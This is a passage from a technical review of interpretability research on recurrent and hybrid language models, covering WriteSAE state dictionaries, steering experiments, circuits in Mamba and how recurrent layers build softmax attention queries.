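Here $w_i$ is the key side of element $i$, $v_i$ is the value side, and $a_i$ is the activation. An element has 256 numbers instead of 16,384.

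Young tested two encoders. One computes each activation from all the entries of the state, and the other uses a second pair of learned vectors:

$$a_i = \tilde{w}_i^{\top} S_t\, \tilde{v}_i$$

This is what the query $\tilde{w}_i$ would retrieve from the state, measured along $\tilde{v}_i$. If the state holds a unit-length value scaled by 3 under a unit-length key, the activation is 3 when the encoder pair matches both, and 0 when only the key matches and the value is perpendicular to $\tilde{v}_i$.

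Each head needs its own dictionary. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, Young trained dictionaries of 2,048 elements on about five million states per head from web text. Training minimises the error in reconstructing the whole state rather than the current write, which is a weakness.

Restricting elements to rank one increases reconstruction error only slightly where a single direction dominates the state. The error was 4% higher than with unrestricted elements in layer 9, but 75% higher in layer 17, where the state is more varied. Many elements were also inactive, including 1,732 of the 2,048 at head 4 of layer 9, the head Young studied most closely.

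### Replacing one write

In the main experiment, Young runs the model up to a position where an element is active, replaces the write at that position in the state with the most active element, and continues the run. Young then compares the next-token probabilities with the original ones using the KL divergence, which is zero if they are identical. Two further runs also remove the write, but one inserts nothing in its place and the other inserts a random rank-one matrix.

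| Model | Recurrent layer | Heads tested | Positions | Learned element beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Gated DeltaNet | Head 4 in layers 1, 9 and 17 | 4,851 | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2-370M | Mamba-2 | Layer 24, head 0 | 2,500 | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Gated DeltaNet | Layer 12, head 8 | 600 | 48% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | DeltaNet, without decay | Layer 12, head 8 | 395 | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | RWKV-7, a related design | Layer 12, head 0 | 6,591 | 45.3% |

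Young's main text describes the 92.4% as the result for one head, but the breakdown by layer covers three heads. The result holds across layer 9, where 15 of the 16 heads had active elements and those heads had rates from 82.6% to 93.2%. At head 4, the average over 87 individual elements was 89.8%, so a few frequent elements don't account for the high rate.

The random-matrix control shows that inserting a matrix of the right shape isn't enough. In Mamba-2, the median divergence was 0.97 for the learned element, 1.62 for deletion and 2.32 for the random matrix.

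The method failed on three of the five models. Young attributes the DeltaNet result to the missing decay. Without decay, the state accumulates every earlier write, so an element trained on the state resembles their average rather than the current write. The failure on Qwen3.5-4B is more worrying because the method succeeded on a model with the same architecture. Undertraining is not the cause, since the larger model's dictionary had the lower reconstruction error, $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$ against $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$. Young concludes that reconstructing the state and matching the write become separate goals at larger scale, and proposes training on the writes directly. In one passage of the appendix, Young claims a rate above 89% for all Qwen3.5 sizes, which can't be right given the 48%.

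### Why beating deletion is a low bar

Inserting the learned element at head 4 of layer 9 worked better than deletion but was still a poor substitute. It changed the model's most likely next token at about 40% of positions, compared with 63% to 70% for deletion. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model changed the top token on half of its difficult test prompts, but it replaced every MLP at every token, whereas Young replaced a single write at one head. The model Young studied has 18 gated DeltaNet layers, according to *dQwen3.5* (2026), and therefore 288 recurrent heads.

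Deleting a single write at this head gave a surprisingly large median divergence of 1.09, against 0.00023 in DeltaNet. The absence of decay might explain part of this gap, but a fault in the patching could also produce it. A simple check would be to remove the model's write, put it back, and confirm that the output doesn't change.

It is also unclear why the learned elements work. Young used cosine to measure how similar they were to the writes they replaced. The cosine is 1 for matrices in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Young calls elements with a median cosine of at least 0.05 registers and the rest bundles. The median for registers was only 0.262, and even at the ideal scale, an element with this cosine accounts for 7% of the write's squared size. Registers beat deletion slightly more often than bundles did (91.4% against 89.0%), but the difference was not statistically significant.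 Even the 26 elements with a negative median cosine beat deletion at 91.5% of positions, although a matrix that points away from the write is further from it than a matrix of zeros.

The elements must therefore help for a reason other than resembling the write. They may follow the dominant direction of the state, so that inserting one keeps the readout closer to normal than deletion would. A comparison with a simpler baseline supports this. Young trained a flat SAE on the state, took its reconstruction, and used singular value decomposition (SVD) to keep only the largest rank-one part. At head 4 of layer 9, this baseline beat deletion at 91.36% of positions, nearly the same as WriteSAE's 91.25%. Young similarly attributes the tie to one direction dominating the state. An even simpler control would use the largest rank-one part of the real state, with no dictionary. If that did equally well,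 the test would provide little evidence about the learned elements.

WriteSAE did have an advantage in Mamba-2, where it won at 82.9% of positions in this comparison, compared with 76.3% for the baseline. Young attributes differences between architectures to the shape of the write, which the paper describes as diagonal for Mamba-2. But Mamba-2 and gated DeltaNet write updates of the same shape and differ in how they forget, as *SinkState* (2026), a method for compressing recurrent states, also notes. This leaves the advantage in Mamba-2 unexplained.

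The dictionaries also vary with the random seed. Fewer than 1% of elements had a close match (a cosine above 0.9) in a dictionary trained from another seed. The division into registers and bundles did recur, but it doesn't predict which elements make good replacements. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examines a similar problem in ordinary SAEs. For circuit tracing, this instability means that graphs built from different dictionaries might share almost no nodes. No independent group appears to have replicated the experiments yet.

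### Predicting the effect on the next token

Young derives a formula for how an element in the state changes the logit of a token. Suppose we add the element $w_i v_i^{\top}$ to the state at token $s$. Later tokens act on it as on any other write, but if their keys are nearly perpendicular to $w_i$, only the decays matter. The query at token $t$ then retrieves $v_i$ in proportion to the match between $w_i$ and $q_t$. The change in the logit of token $T$ is approximately

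$$\Delta \ell_T \approx G\,\big(w_i^{\top} q_t\big)\,\big(v_i^{\top} W_O^{\top} u_T\big)$$

where $W_O$ is the head's output projection and $u_T$ is the output embedding of $T$. (Young prints the last factor without $W_O$, but the two vectors would then have different lengths.) The number $G$ combines the decays with everything that later layers do to the size of the effect. With $G = 0.8$, a query match of 0.5 and a token match of 2, the logit rises by 0.8.

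The formula had a median $R^2$ of 0.98 across eight elements, where 1 is a perfect prediction, and the same median in a larger audit of 50 elements. However, Young fits $G$ to the measured effects. The appendix describes one fitted value for each combination of prompt, element and token, which would leave the formula almost nothing to predict. Elsewhere it says that $G$ doesn't depend on the token. In that case, the score would at least show that the formula correctly predicts the relative effects on different tokens. The formula is accurate only for the model's top candidate tokens, and $R^2$ falls to about 0.05 for the token ranked 50th.

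In the second test, Young chose a target token, calculated the value direction that should raise its logit, and wrote it at one position. Across 2,000 such edits, the logit moved in the predicted direction 84.6% of the time. The pooled $R^2$ was −0.06, so the formula predicted the size of individual changes slightly worse than a constant guess would. The output gate may be part of the reason, because it can change the direction of $v_i$, which a single number $G$ can't represent.

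On Mamba-2 and on the tested head of Qwen3.5-4B, $R^2$ was negative even in the first kind of test. The formula can therefore help choose a promising direction at one head of one small model, but it is not accurate enough to supply edge weights for an attribution graph.

### Steering generated text

Larger edits can change the text the model generates. Young wrote the calculated direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own write, and let the model generate 20 tokens. For target tokens that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share of continuations containing the target rose from 33.3% to 100%. With an edit half as large, the share rose to 66.7%. Targets in three other groups started at much lower ranks and never appeared, with or without the edit.

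The 100% figure covers 300 trials, but they are not 300 independent cases. The experiment combined 30 prompts, five positions and eight targets in four groups, so each group probably had only two target tokens. The same edit had no effect in Mamba-2 over 3,600 trials. More importantly, the direction comes from the model's output weights, not from the learned dictionary, so the result shows that one head's state can influence generation but doesn't test the dictionary's elements.

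Two other experiments use elements. In one, deleting the write wherever element 412 was active lowered the log-probability of "space", the token that the element most promotes, by a median of 0.116 nats, which is a drop in probability of about 11%. The effect is statistically clear but hardly matters for the output, because the median rank of "space" was 68,485 before the edit.

In the other experiment, Young amplified elements that are most active at sentence boundaries in Qwen3.5-4B. The number of line breaks per 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2 at five times the normal activation, but rose to 13.4 at ten times. Amplifying random elements to ten times gave 19.0. Young used dictionaries from the 0.8-billion-parameter model without retraining them, although there is no reason to expect the directions in two separately trained models to correspond. The change in line breaks may be real, but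 it's weak evidence that the dictionary found meaningful features of the larger model. A similar attempt to change the number of capitalised words failed.

A recurrent state can be steered without a dictionary. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) adjusts the write strength $\beta_t$ of gated DeltaNet at chosen parts of the prompt, which weakens or strengthens whole writes. *The Key Handoff* (2026) replaces the recurrent memory with one that holds a different fact, which shifts the answer in four hybrids. A dictionary would have to allow finer edits than these to be worth building.

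### Directions labelled with words

A later method gives each direction in the state a readable label from the start. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading a transformer's residual stream, to recurrent states. They ask how a small change in the state would alter the model's final residual vectors, and average the answer over 1,000 texts:

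$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial S_t}\right]$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of the final vectors at the current and later tokens. Multiplying a state by $J$ gives a vector that the model's output layer can turn into a ranking of words. Each word in the vocabulary also has a direction in the state that tends to promote that word. The method needs no dictionary training, so the directions can't depend on a training seed.

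Wang and Reid tested whether the lens could find a concept that the model needs but the prompt doesn't mention. In a question about the US state where the Space Needle stands, for example, the hidden concept is Seattle. On Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters, the recurrent state did better than the residual stream on all six types of task. For the order of arithmetic operations, it scored 0.795 against 0.460, on a scale where 1 means the lens always ranks the concept first. For questions with a hidden intermediate step, the scores were 0.557 and 0.475, and combining the two sources raised the score to 0.679. In the Space Needle example, Seattle dropped out of the top 100 in the residual stream, then reappeared there at the end of the prompt. In between, it stayed at the top of the state's ranking in one layer, so tracing only the residual stream at that point would miss it.

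Changing the state and residual stream together along these directions put a chosen word among Mamba-2's top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials. Getting the model to reason with the new concept was much harder. For example, if an edit replaces Einstein with Newton in a question about a first name, the model should answer "Isaac", but edits of this kind often made it output the inserted concept itself. On Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the required answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing the state and residual stream together produced it in none.

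The labels make these directions easier to read than WriteSAE's elements, but they cover only concepts that correspond to a single token. They describe an average effect over many texts, whereas an attribution graph needs the effect on one prompt. They also describe what the state holds after many writes, not what any one token added. Wang and Reid tested pure Mamba models and one Mamba-2 hybrid, Nemotron 3.5, but no gated DeltaNet model. Applying $J$ to each WriteSAE element would combine the two methods and list the words that the element tends to promote.

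### From one write to a replacement model

A replacement model would have to replace the writes at all 288 heads and every token. Errors would then accumulate across layers, as in any replacement model, and also across tokens, because an inaccurate write distorts every later readout until it decays. Young's main test avoids both problems because it replaces the write at only one head and one position. Young also compared rank-one and rank-two elements across all the heads of a single layer, layer 9. The model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, was almost the same for both (20.35 and 20.36).

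A more basic problem is that WriteSAE computes its activations from the state. The original layer has to produce the state before the dictionary can say which element should replace the write. An encoder like a transcoder's would instead read the residual stream at token $t$:

$$\beta_t k_t v_t^{\top} \approx \sum_i z_i(x_t)\, w_i v_i^{\top}$$

This should be easier to learn than a MambaCoder, which has to estimate the effect of earlier tokens from the current vector alone. The write depends only on the current token and the few before it that the convolution mixes in, so an encoder that covered those positions could in principle make the error arbitrarily small. It would also show part of where the key comes from, which a graph with frozen keys can't do. Each element contains both a key and a value, so the edges into it would include edges from features that matter only because they determine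 where the value goes.

The edges out of an element follow from the unrolled recurrence. With queries, decays, erase factors and the output gate frozen, element $i$ at token $s$ would contribute

$$z_i(x_s)\;\big(q_t^{\top} A_t \cdots A_{s+1}\, w_i\big)\;\big(f_{\text{enc}}^{\,i'}\big)^{\!\top} W_O\, G_t\, v_i$$

to feature $i'$ at token $t$, where $A_j$ is the factor by which token $j$ decays and erases the state, and $G_t$ is the matrix of frozen gate and normalisation factors from the earlier edge formula. If $i'$ is an element in a later layer, the same expression gives an edge between two elements.

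No one has built such a graph. Young reports that three elements at layer 9 strongly influence particular "later attention heads" in layers 5, 17 and 21. But layer 5 comes before layer 9, so information written at layer 9 can't reach it within a single forward pass. None of the three layers uses softmax attention either, according to *TinyCeNN-LM* (2026), which replaces attention layers in the same model and places softmax attention only in layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23. These links need rechecking before anyone uses them as edges.

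With erasure, the elements could represent either the plain write or the corrected write $k_t u_t^{\top}$, which combines erasing and writing in a single rank-one matrix. *SPARE* (2026), another compression method, expresses the update in the corrected form. This form would remove the erase factors from the edge formula, leaving only the decays. But the corrected write depends on what the state already holds under the key, which an encoder can't determine from the current token. Using the plain write avoids this problem but leaves the erasures frozen and unexplained.

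## What have mechanistic studies found inside state-space models?

Studies of purely recurrent language models have found features and circuits that closely resemble those of transformers. The clearest difference is that Mamba often writes a token's information into the recurrent state one position late, because a short convolution carries it forward first. It is less clear whether anyone has found a complete circuit. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) found two sets of heads in Mamba-2 that barely overlap, yet removing either can do comparable damage.

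### Tracing a name through Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso carried out the first circuit analysis of Mamba in 2024, on a model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. They used indirect object identification, a standard test case from research on transformers. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office, and the text ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The correct next word is "Lucas", the only name that appears just once. The model gets about 96% of such prompts right.

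To find the layers responsible, they ran the model on a second prompt in which a different name was the right answer. They then patched activations from that run into the original one, one layer and token at a time. The output moved furthest towards the other answer when they patched layer 0 or layer 39 (counting from zero). They identified the same two layers by deleting each layer's output in turn. They could remove about half of the other layers with little loss of accuracy.

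A layer can matter because it moves information between tokens or because it processes each token in place. To tell which, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso fed activations from the altered prompt into the convolution of every layer, which stops the layers from moving the information needed for the correct answer between tokens. They then restored layers one at a time, always choosing the one that raised accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every resulting set, and layer 0 was missing from 82% of them. Layer 0 therefore seems to process tokens mostly in place, while layer 39 moves the names between tokens.

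Layer 39 writes the names into its recurrent state one token late. For example, it writes "Isaac" at the comma that follows the name. To check whether an earlier layer had moved the name there, the researchers patched each position of layer 39's convolution separately. The effect came from the position that reads the previous token, so the convolution does the shifting. The researchers don't know what purpose the shift serves. The layer delivers its result almost entirely to the last token of the prompt. Removing its connections from all other positions lowered a reduced circuit's accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

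### Names as directions

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also tested whether layer 39 stores names linearly. For each name and each of the five places where a name can occur in the prompt, they averaged 50 to 100 of the vectors that enter the recurrence. They then exchanged one name for another by subtraction and addition:

$$x' = x - \mu_{\text{old}} + \mu_{\text{new}}$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the recurrence at the token after the name, and each $\mu$ is the average for a name. More than 95% of these edits changed the output as intended. Averages from the first three places were interchangeable, but they worked much worse in the fourth and fifth, where a name occurs for the second time. The vectors therefore encode whether a name is new or repeated. The convolution can't detect the repetition because it reaches back only two tokens in this model, so an earlier layer must mark it.

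This supports feature-based methods, which assume that a concept corresponds to a direction one can add or remove. It is weaker evidence for a graph with frozen gates. In Mamba, the vector that enters the recurrence serves as the value, and the layer also computes the key, query and step size from it, so each edit changed all four. A more direct test would repeat the exchange with the key, query and step size fixed at their original values. If the output still changed in 95% of cases, the path that a frozen graph keeps would be enough to explain the result.

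### Edges from gradients

Patching every connection between layers separately takes one run per connection. Edge attribution patching estimates all of them at once from gradients. The score of the edge from layer $i$ to a later layer $j$ is

$$\text{attr}_{i \to j} = (\tilde{y}_i - y_i) \cdot \nabla_{x_j} L$$

where $y_i$ is the output of layer $i$ on the original prompt, $\tilde{y}_i$ is its output on the altered one, and the last factor is the sensitivity of the performance measure $L$ to the input of layer $j$. The usual version adds up the scores over all tokens. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso kept a separate score for each token, so that their graph shows which name travels along which edge. They also pruned a graph without token positions, using a slower method that tests edges individually. The remaining circuit got 88% of new prompts right.

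This was an early graph for a recurrent model, similar to an attribution graph but with whole layers as nodes. Its gradients pass through the gates, keys and queries, so unlike a frozen graph, it includes their influence to a first approximation. However, an edge from layer 9 to layer 39 shows only that the first affects the second, while a feature graph can also show which features are involved. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso proposed training SAEs to provide this detail.

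### Factual recall and methods borrowed from transformers

Two other studies from 2024 had already applied transformer methods to Mamba. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau) traced factual associations to the middle layers of the network and used rank-one model editing, which changes a stored fact by adding an outer product to one weight matrix. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose) showed that three more techniques work on Mamba: steering the model by adding the difference between activations on contrasting prompts, using the tuned lens to read a provisional prediction from a middle layer, and using probes to recover knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's answers. These results were early evidence that Mamba's activations can be interpreted, but they don't explain how the recurrence moves information.

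*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy et al., 2025) blocks the flow of information between selected pairs of tokens, which amounts to setting the token-to-token weight $M_{ts}$ to zero in the unrolled recurrence. The same operation could check an attribution graph. If the graph is right and nothing else in the model changes in response, removing one weight should change a later feature by the sum of the edges that pass through that weight.

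### Do Mamba and transformers learn the same features?

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared a Mamba model of 130 million parameters with Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of both models and recorded the activations on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature $i$, they looked for the Mamba feature $j$ whose activations correlated with it most strongly:

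$$\rho_i = \max_j \, \operatorname{corr}\big(a_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, a_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big)$$

The average was 0.74, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Comparing two Pythia models trained from different random seeds gave 0.76, and comparing two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model gave 0.81. Most of the mismatch therefore comes from randomness in training, and the change of architecture adds little. Individual neurons, however, had almost no counterparts in the other model.

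The comparison slightly favours Mamba because it has 24 layers and Pythia has 12. Each feature had about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba and 295,000 in the second Pythia, and the highest correlation tends to rise with the number of candidates. The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, which two models trained on the same text would almost certainly both learn. More complex features typically correlated at 0.3 to 0.8. The result suggests that a hybrid's residual stream will contain features about as readable as a transformer's, but it doesn't show that the layers compute those features in the same way.

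### Induction through a convolution

Wang and colleagues then examined induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later repeats "Harry", the model should predict "Potter". In transformers, this usually takes two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about "Harry" to the position of "Potter". When "Harry" recurs, the second finds that position and copies "Potter" from it.

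They located Mamba's version with path patching, which replaces activations only along chosen paths. Layer 17's state had the largest effect, layer 20's had a weaker one, and the other layers' states had almost none. In layer 17, the decisive write occurs one token after the pair, at "said" in this example. By then the convolution has mixed "Harry" and "Potter" into a single vector, which the layer writes to the state. When "Harry" recurs, the model retrieves "Potter" from the state. The convolution thus does the job of the first attention head, in the same layer as the retrieval.

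The delay matches the one in the name circuit, although the two studies used different tasks and model sizes. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora et al., 2025) adds evidence from small models trained on associative recall, in which a model sees key-value pairs and must return the value when its key reappears. The paper attributes Mamba's success on this task to its short convolution.

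In circuit tracing, the convolution's effect on stored content is easier to follow than its effect on keys. A graph can trace the content of "Potter" back through the convolution to the right word, whereas a heatmap of token-to-token weights alone would highlight "said". But the first "Harry" matters mainly through the key under which the layer stores "Potter", and a frozen graph holds that key constant. Changing the first "Harry" to "Sally" would probably stop the later "Harry" from retrieving "Potter", yet the graph might show no important edge from the first "Harry", as in the "Aunt Sally" example for transformers. Capturing this effect in Mamba would require tracing features through the convolution and the SiLU into the key.

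### A doubtful bottleneck in layer 20

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, tried to use interpretability to improve Mamba. They report that layer 20 of the 130-million-parameter model is a bottleneck, and that amplifying certain "activation subspaces" there improves performance. In the steering step, these subspaces are individual entries of a 768-number vector. They selected the 668 entries that varied most across texts, treating this variation as a sign of sensitivity to the step size, and multiplied 435 of them by five and 155 by two. They report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks.

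The selection covers 87% of the vector, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that information passes through a few subspaces. The reported gains are also inconsistent. For Mamba, the paper reports an average improvement of 23.32% and a maximum of 17.5%, which is possible only if the two figures use different units. It reports the largest gain on IFEval, a test of instruction following, but its comparison of steering targets shows 72.5% accuracy on that test both with the chosen steering and without any. On the text used for tuning, multiplying by five raised accuracy from 47.0% to 48.5%.

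The ablations are even more puzzling. Removing layer 20 raised accuracy from 63.5% to 77.0%, and removing the sensitive entries raised it to 78.0%. But Mohan and colleagues had chosen most of the amplified entries because removing any one of them lowered accuracy by at least 2%. They also describe ablating a single parameter in the same layer as catastrophic. A group of activations could be harmful together and useful individually, but then it would be surprising if amplifying them helped. The evaluation itself may be flawed. For example, the unmodified 130-million-parameter model scores 100% on LongBench v2, a benchmark for reasoning over long texts, even with the inputs cut to 256 tokens.

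The paper's similarity scores also call for caution. It reports scores of 0.78 for activation similarity and 0.23 for functional similarity between Mamba and a transformer, and concludes that features which look alike often encode different information. If correct, this would undermine the encouraging reading of the 0.74 that Wang and colleagues found. However, the appendix with these scores gives no formula for them, so they can't be compared with Wang and colleagues' result.

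Another score measures how much different facts use the same entries of the vector. In the first layer, the sets for two facts share 744 entries on average, with a Jaccard similarity (shared entries divided by all entries in either set) of 0.97, so each set must contain about 756 of the 768 entries. Two random sets of that size would also share about 744, so the overlap contains no information about facts. In the last layer, the sets have about 578 entries and share 483, which is more than the roughly 435 expected by chance, but a much weaker effect than the first layer's 0.97 might suggest.

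The location of the bottleneck may still deserve attention, because a late layer that moves much of the information would fit all three studies. Wang and colleagues found that layer 20 was the second most important layer for induction. For the 370-million-parameter Mamba, Mohan and colleagues place the bottleneck in layer 40, next to layer 39, which moves names. However, the three studies used such different measures that the agreement could be a coincidence.

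### The state sink

Many transformers direct much of their attention to the first token even when it is uninformative, a pattern called an attention sink. Jiang and Zhang studied a related pattern in Mamba, which they call the state sink. Mamba's step size is unusually large at boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker that opens a text, so the model writes these tokens strongly into its state. In Mamba-2, all channels in a head share one step size, so Jiang and Zhang looked for the heads responsible for the state sink.

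They selected heads by how much their step-size signal rises at boundary tokens. One set, the specialists, contains heads that respond to the opening marker but not to line breaks, punctuation or whitespace. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, about 5% of the heads qualify. A second set contains the 254 heads with the highest activation. The two sets share 13 heads, about as many as two random sets of this size would.

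The table shows how much the model's loss rose when Jiang and Zhang switched off the output of each set, compared with switching off random sets of the same size. They measured the loss on the first eight tokens after the opening marker and on predictions of a line break.

| Model and target | Specialists | Highest activation | Specialists, without shared heads | Highest activation, without shared heads |
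|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, after the opening marker | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, after the opening marker | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

*Values are in nats. A negative value means that removing the set did less damage than removing random heads.*

Both full sets of heads matter in every row, so neither selection rule finds all the important heads. But the 11 to 13 shared heads contribute more to this result than the small overlap suggests. When they are excluded from both sets, one of the two sets loses its effect in three of the four rows. Both remaining sets matter only for line breaks in the larger model.

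The specialists are also important for retrieval, a different task. Jiang and Zhang hid a piece of information in about 1,000 tokens of text, and the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 retrieved it in all 30 trials. It failed in all 30 without the specialists, but removing a random set of the same size, or other heads with similarly strong step-size signals, did no harm. In the original Mamba, removing other channels with similarly strong signals eliminated retrieval, so the specialists weren't the only essential group in that model.

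### What it takes to find "the" circuit

An ablation can show that a set of components matters, but not that the set is complete or that no other set would do. If an output is the sum of contributions from two heads, removing either head lowers the output, so two researchers who each find one head could both mistake it for the whole circuit. If instead either head can produce the full output when the other is missing, removing one changes nothing, and both researchers would wrongly conclude that their head is irrelevant.

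The state-sink results could involve both situations. The damage from removing either set is compatible with one large circuit that each selection rule partly identifies. Some heads may also partly compensate for others. Removing the specialists together with heads that respond to exactly two kinds of boundary token raised the loss on line breaks by 9.36 nats in the larger model, more than the 6.63 nats obtained by adding the separate effects. For text after the opening marker, however, the joint effect was smaller than the sum.

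To show that a circuit is the only one for a behaviour, researchers would need to show that its components preserve the behaviour with everything else patched out, and that a serious search fails to find a different set that does the same. The name circuit in Mamba meets the first condition fairly well, with 88% accuracy. The second hasn't been tested, because the search added or removed components step by step and stopped at one solution.

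Jiang and Zhang recommend a low-effort check in which researchers locate the components again with a different method, then remove the ones on which the two methods disagree. They want researchers to recheck earlier localisations in models with shared gates, and they cite Sharma and colleagues as an example. That example doesn't fit, because the study predates Mamba-2 and examined the original Mamba, in which each channel has its own step size. The general advice still applies to attribution graphs, because pruning a graph also selects a subset of components, and another transcoder could yield a different subset, as the unstable WriteSAE dictionaries suggest. Researchers could train two transcoders and test the paths that appear in only one of the resulting graphs.

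### How much do the gates matter?

Jiang and Zhang also changed the step sizes of the specialists directly while leaving the heads in place. In Mamba-2, the step size is

$$\Delta_t = \log\big(1 + e^{\,w \cdot x_t + b}\big)$$

where $w \cdot x_t$ depends on the text and $b$ is a learned constant. Setting the part that depends on the text to zero, or replacing it with its median, raised the loss by at most 0.16 nats. Switching off the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The signal that identified these heads therefore contributes little to their effect.

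This is encouraging for replacement models, because the influence on the step size, which a frozen graph omits, seems small for these heads. But the result covers only about 5% of the heads in the larger model and a few kinds of token, and the researchers didn't repeat the retrieval test with altered step sizes. In the original Mamba, replacing the specialists' step sizes with their median raised the loss on line breaks by 3.03 nats at 2.8 billion parameters, but by only 0.39 nats after the opening marker. How much a frozen graph omits therefore probably depends on the type of layer and the task.

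The circuits found in these studies may not exist in the same form in hybrids. None of the Mamba models studied had softmax attention, so they had to learn induction and name retrieval through the recurrent state. A hybrid could perform both tasks in its few softmax layers and use its recurrent layers for something else.

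## How do recurrent layers steer softmax attention, and would an attribution graph show it?

In the hybrids studied so far, recurrent layers steer softmax attention mainly by building its query, the vector that determines which earlier tokens a softmax head reads. A standard attribution graph wouldn't show this because it holds attention patterns fixed and has no edges for what influences them. Researchers at Anthropic have a method for explaining attention scores in transformers that should extend to queries built by recurrent layers, although no one appears to have tried this yet.

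### Retrieval in a few attention heads

Earlier work attributed only a small role in retrieval to recurrent layers. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) compared a transformer with two pure Mamba models and found the same two-step mechanism in a few heads of each. A gather head collects a segment of text, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, into the segment's last token, often a line break. Then, at the end of the prompt, an aggregate head in a later layer reads these summaries and copies the one that fits the question.

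In a shortened version of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, disabling a single gather head or a single aggregate head cut accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU from 66% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Recurrent heads do the same job less precisely because their token-to-token weights spread to neighbouring tokens. The shortened Llama reached 98% of its score with one aggregate head, while a Mamba-2 model needed two heads to reach 95% of its own.

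In hybrids, softmax attention does the aggregation. Bick and colleagues tested Zamba2-7B, which combines Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers, by preventing nine attention heads from attending to earlier tokens when the model processed the end of the prompt. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on tests of general knowledge stayed at about 70%.

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off all the attention heads in two RecurrentGemma models and a Jamba model. None of the three could then find a sentence hidden in a longer text, even when the prompt repeated the text. Keeping about 15% of the heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval. Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention and that the recurrent layers contribute nothing. The first claim holds for these models, but the second doesn't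 follow, because switching off attention would also break retrieval if the recurrent layers built the query and attention did the lookup.

### The Encode–Address circuit

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found this division of labour in Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0. Each prompt lists eight key-value pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood". It asks for the value of one key and ends with the start of the answer, "The value of mango is", so the next word should be "wood". They also used a format with one entry per line and another with the value before the key, with 100 prompts in each.

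Their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has eight blocks, each with three gated DeltaNet layers followed by a softmax layer. To find where the lookup happens, Zeng and colleagues cut the model off after a given layer and read a prediction from what remained. The truncated model picked among the eight values at random until it included layer 19, a softmax layer that they call the reader. Accuracy then jumped two-thirds of the way from chance to the full model's level.

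They then intervened on the recurrent blocks in two ways. **Removal** zeroes the output of a block's recurrent layers at every token and leaves the MLPs in place. **Transplant** takes two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, for example about "banana" and "ginger", and copies a block's output at the final token from the first prompt into the second. It succeeds if the model then gives the value of "banana".

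Transplanting the block just before the reader (layers 16 to 18), which Zeng and colleagues call the Address block, succeeded in 99% of pairs on the main format and in 97% and 98% on the other two. Transplanting any other block had no effect, and neither did copying the Address block's output at the dictionary tokens instead of the final token.

Removing the Address block left accuracy on the main format at 100%, even though the reader's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Two later softmax layers, 23 and 27, recovered the answer. The damage did show in the model's preference for the right value over an alternative, which fell from 23.8 to 11.6 logits.

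The first block, which the researchers call Encode, showed the opposite pattern. Removing it reduced accuracy to 1%, but transplanting it never redirected the answer. They conclude that it preserves the identity of each token for later layers. The drop in accuracy is weak evidence about retrieval in particular, because removing the block damages the whole model, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 1,059. When they replaced the block with a linear map applied to each token separately, accuracy returned to 100% and perplexity was 44.7, so the block doesn't need to move information between tokens for this task.

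### From the recurrent state to the query

The reader's attention depends on the query at the final token and the keys at the dictionary tokens. Zeng and colleagues combined queries and keys from runs with and without the Address block to find out which of the two it controls. When the query came from a run without the block, the reader gave the right entry the most attention in only about half of the prompts, but when the keys came from such a run, it did so in every prompt.

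The block gets its information from its recurrent state. When the researchers copied the states of all three layers from one prompt into another just before the final token, the model answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Copying the vector that enters the block at the final token, while leaving the states unchanged, never had this effect.

This test is short-range because the queried key comes only two words before the end of the main prompt. If the copied state included the convolution's record of recent tokens, the convolution could have caused part of the effect.

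*The Key Handoff* provides a harder test, in which the question doesn't mention the key. In the prompt, a ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the garden, and the question is where the ball is. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath copied the final token's residual vector from one such story into another in which Alice is somewhere else. The model should give Alice's location in the new story if the vector carries "Alice", or her location in the old story if the vector already carries the answer.

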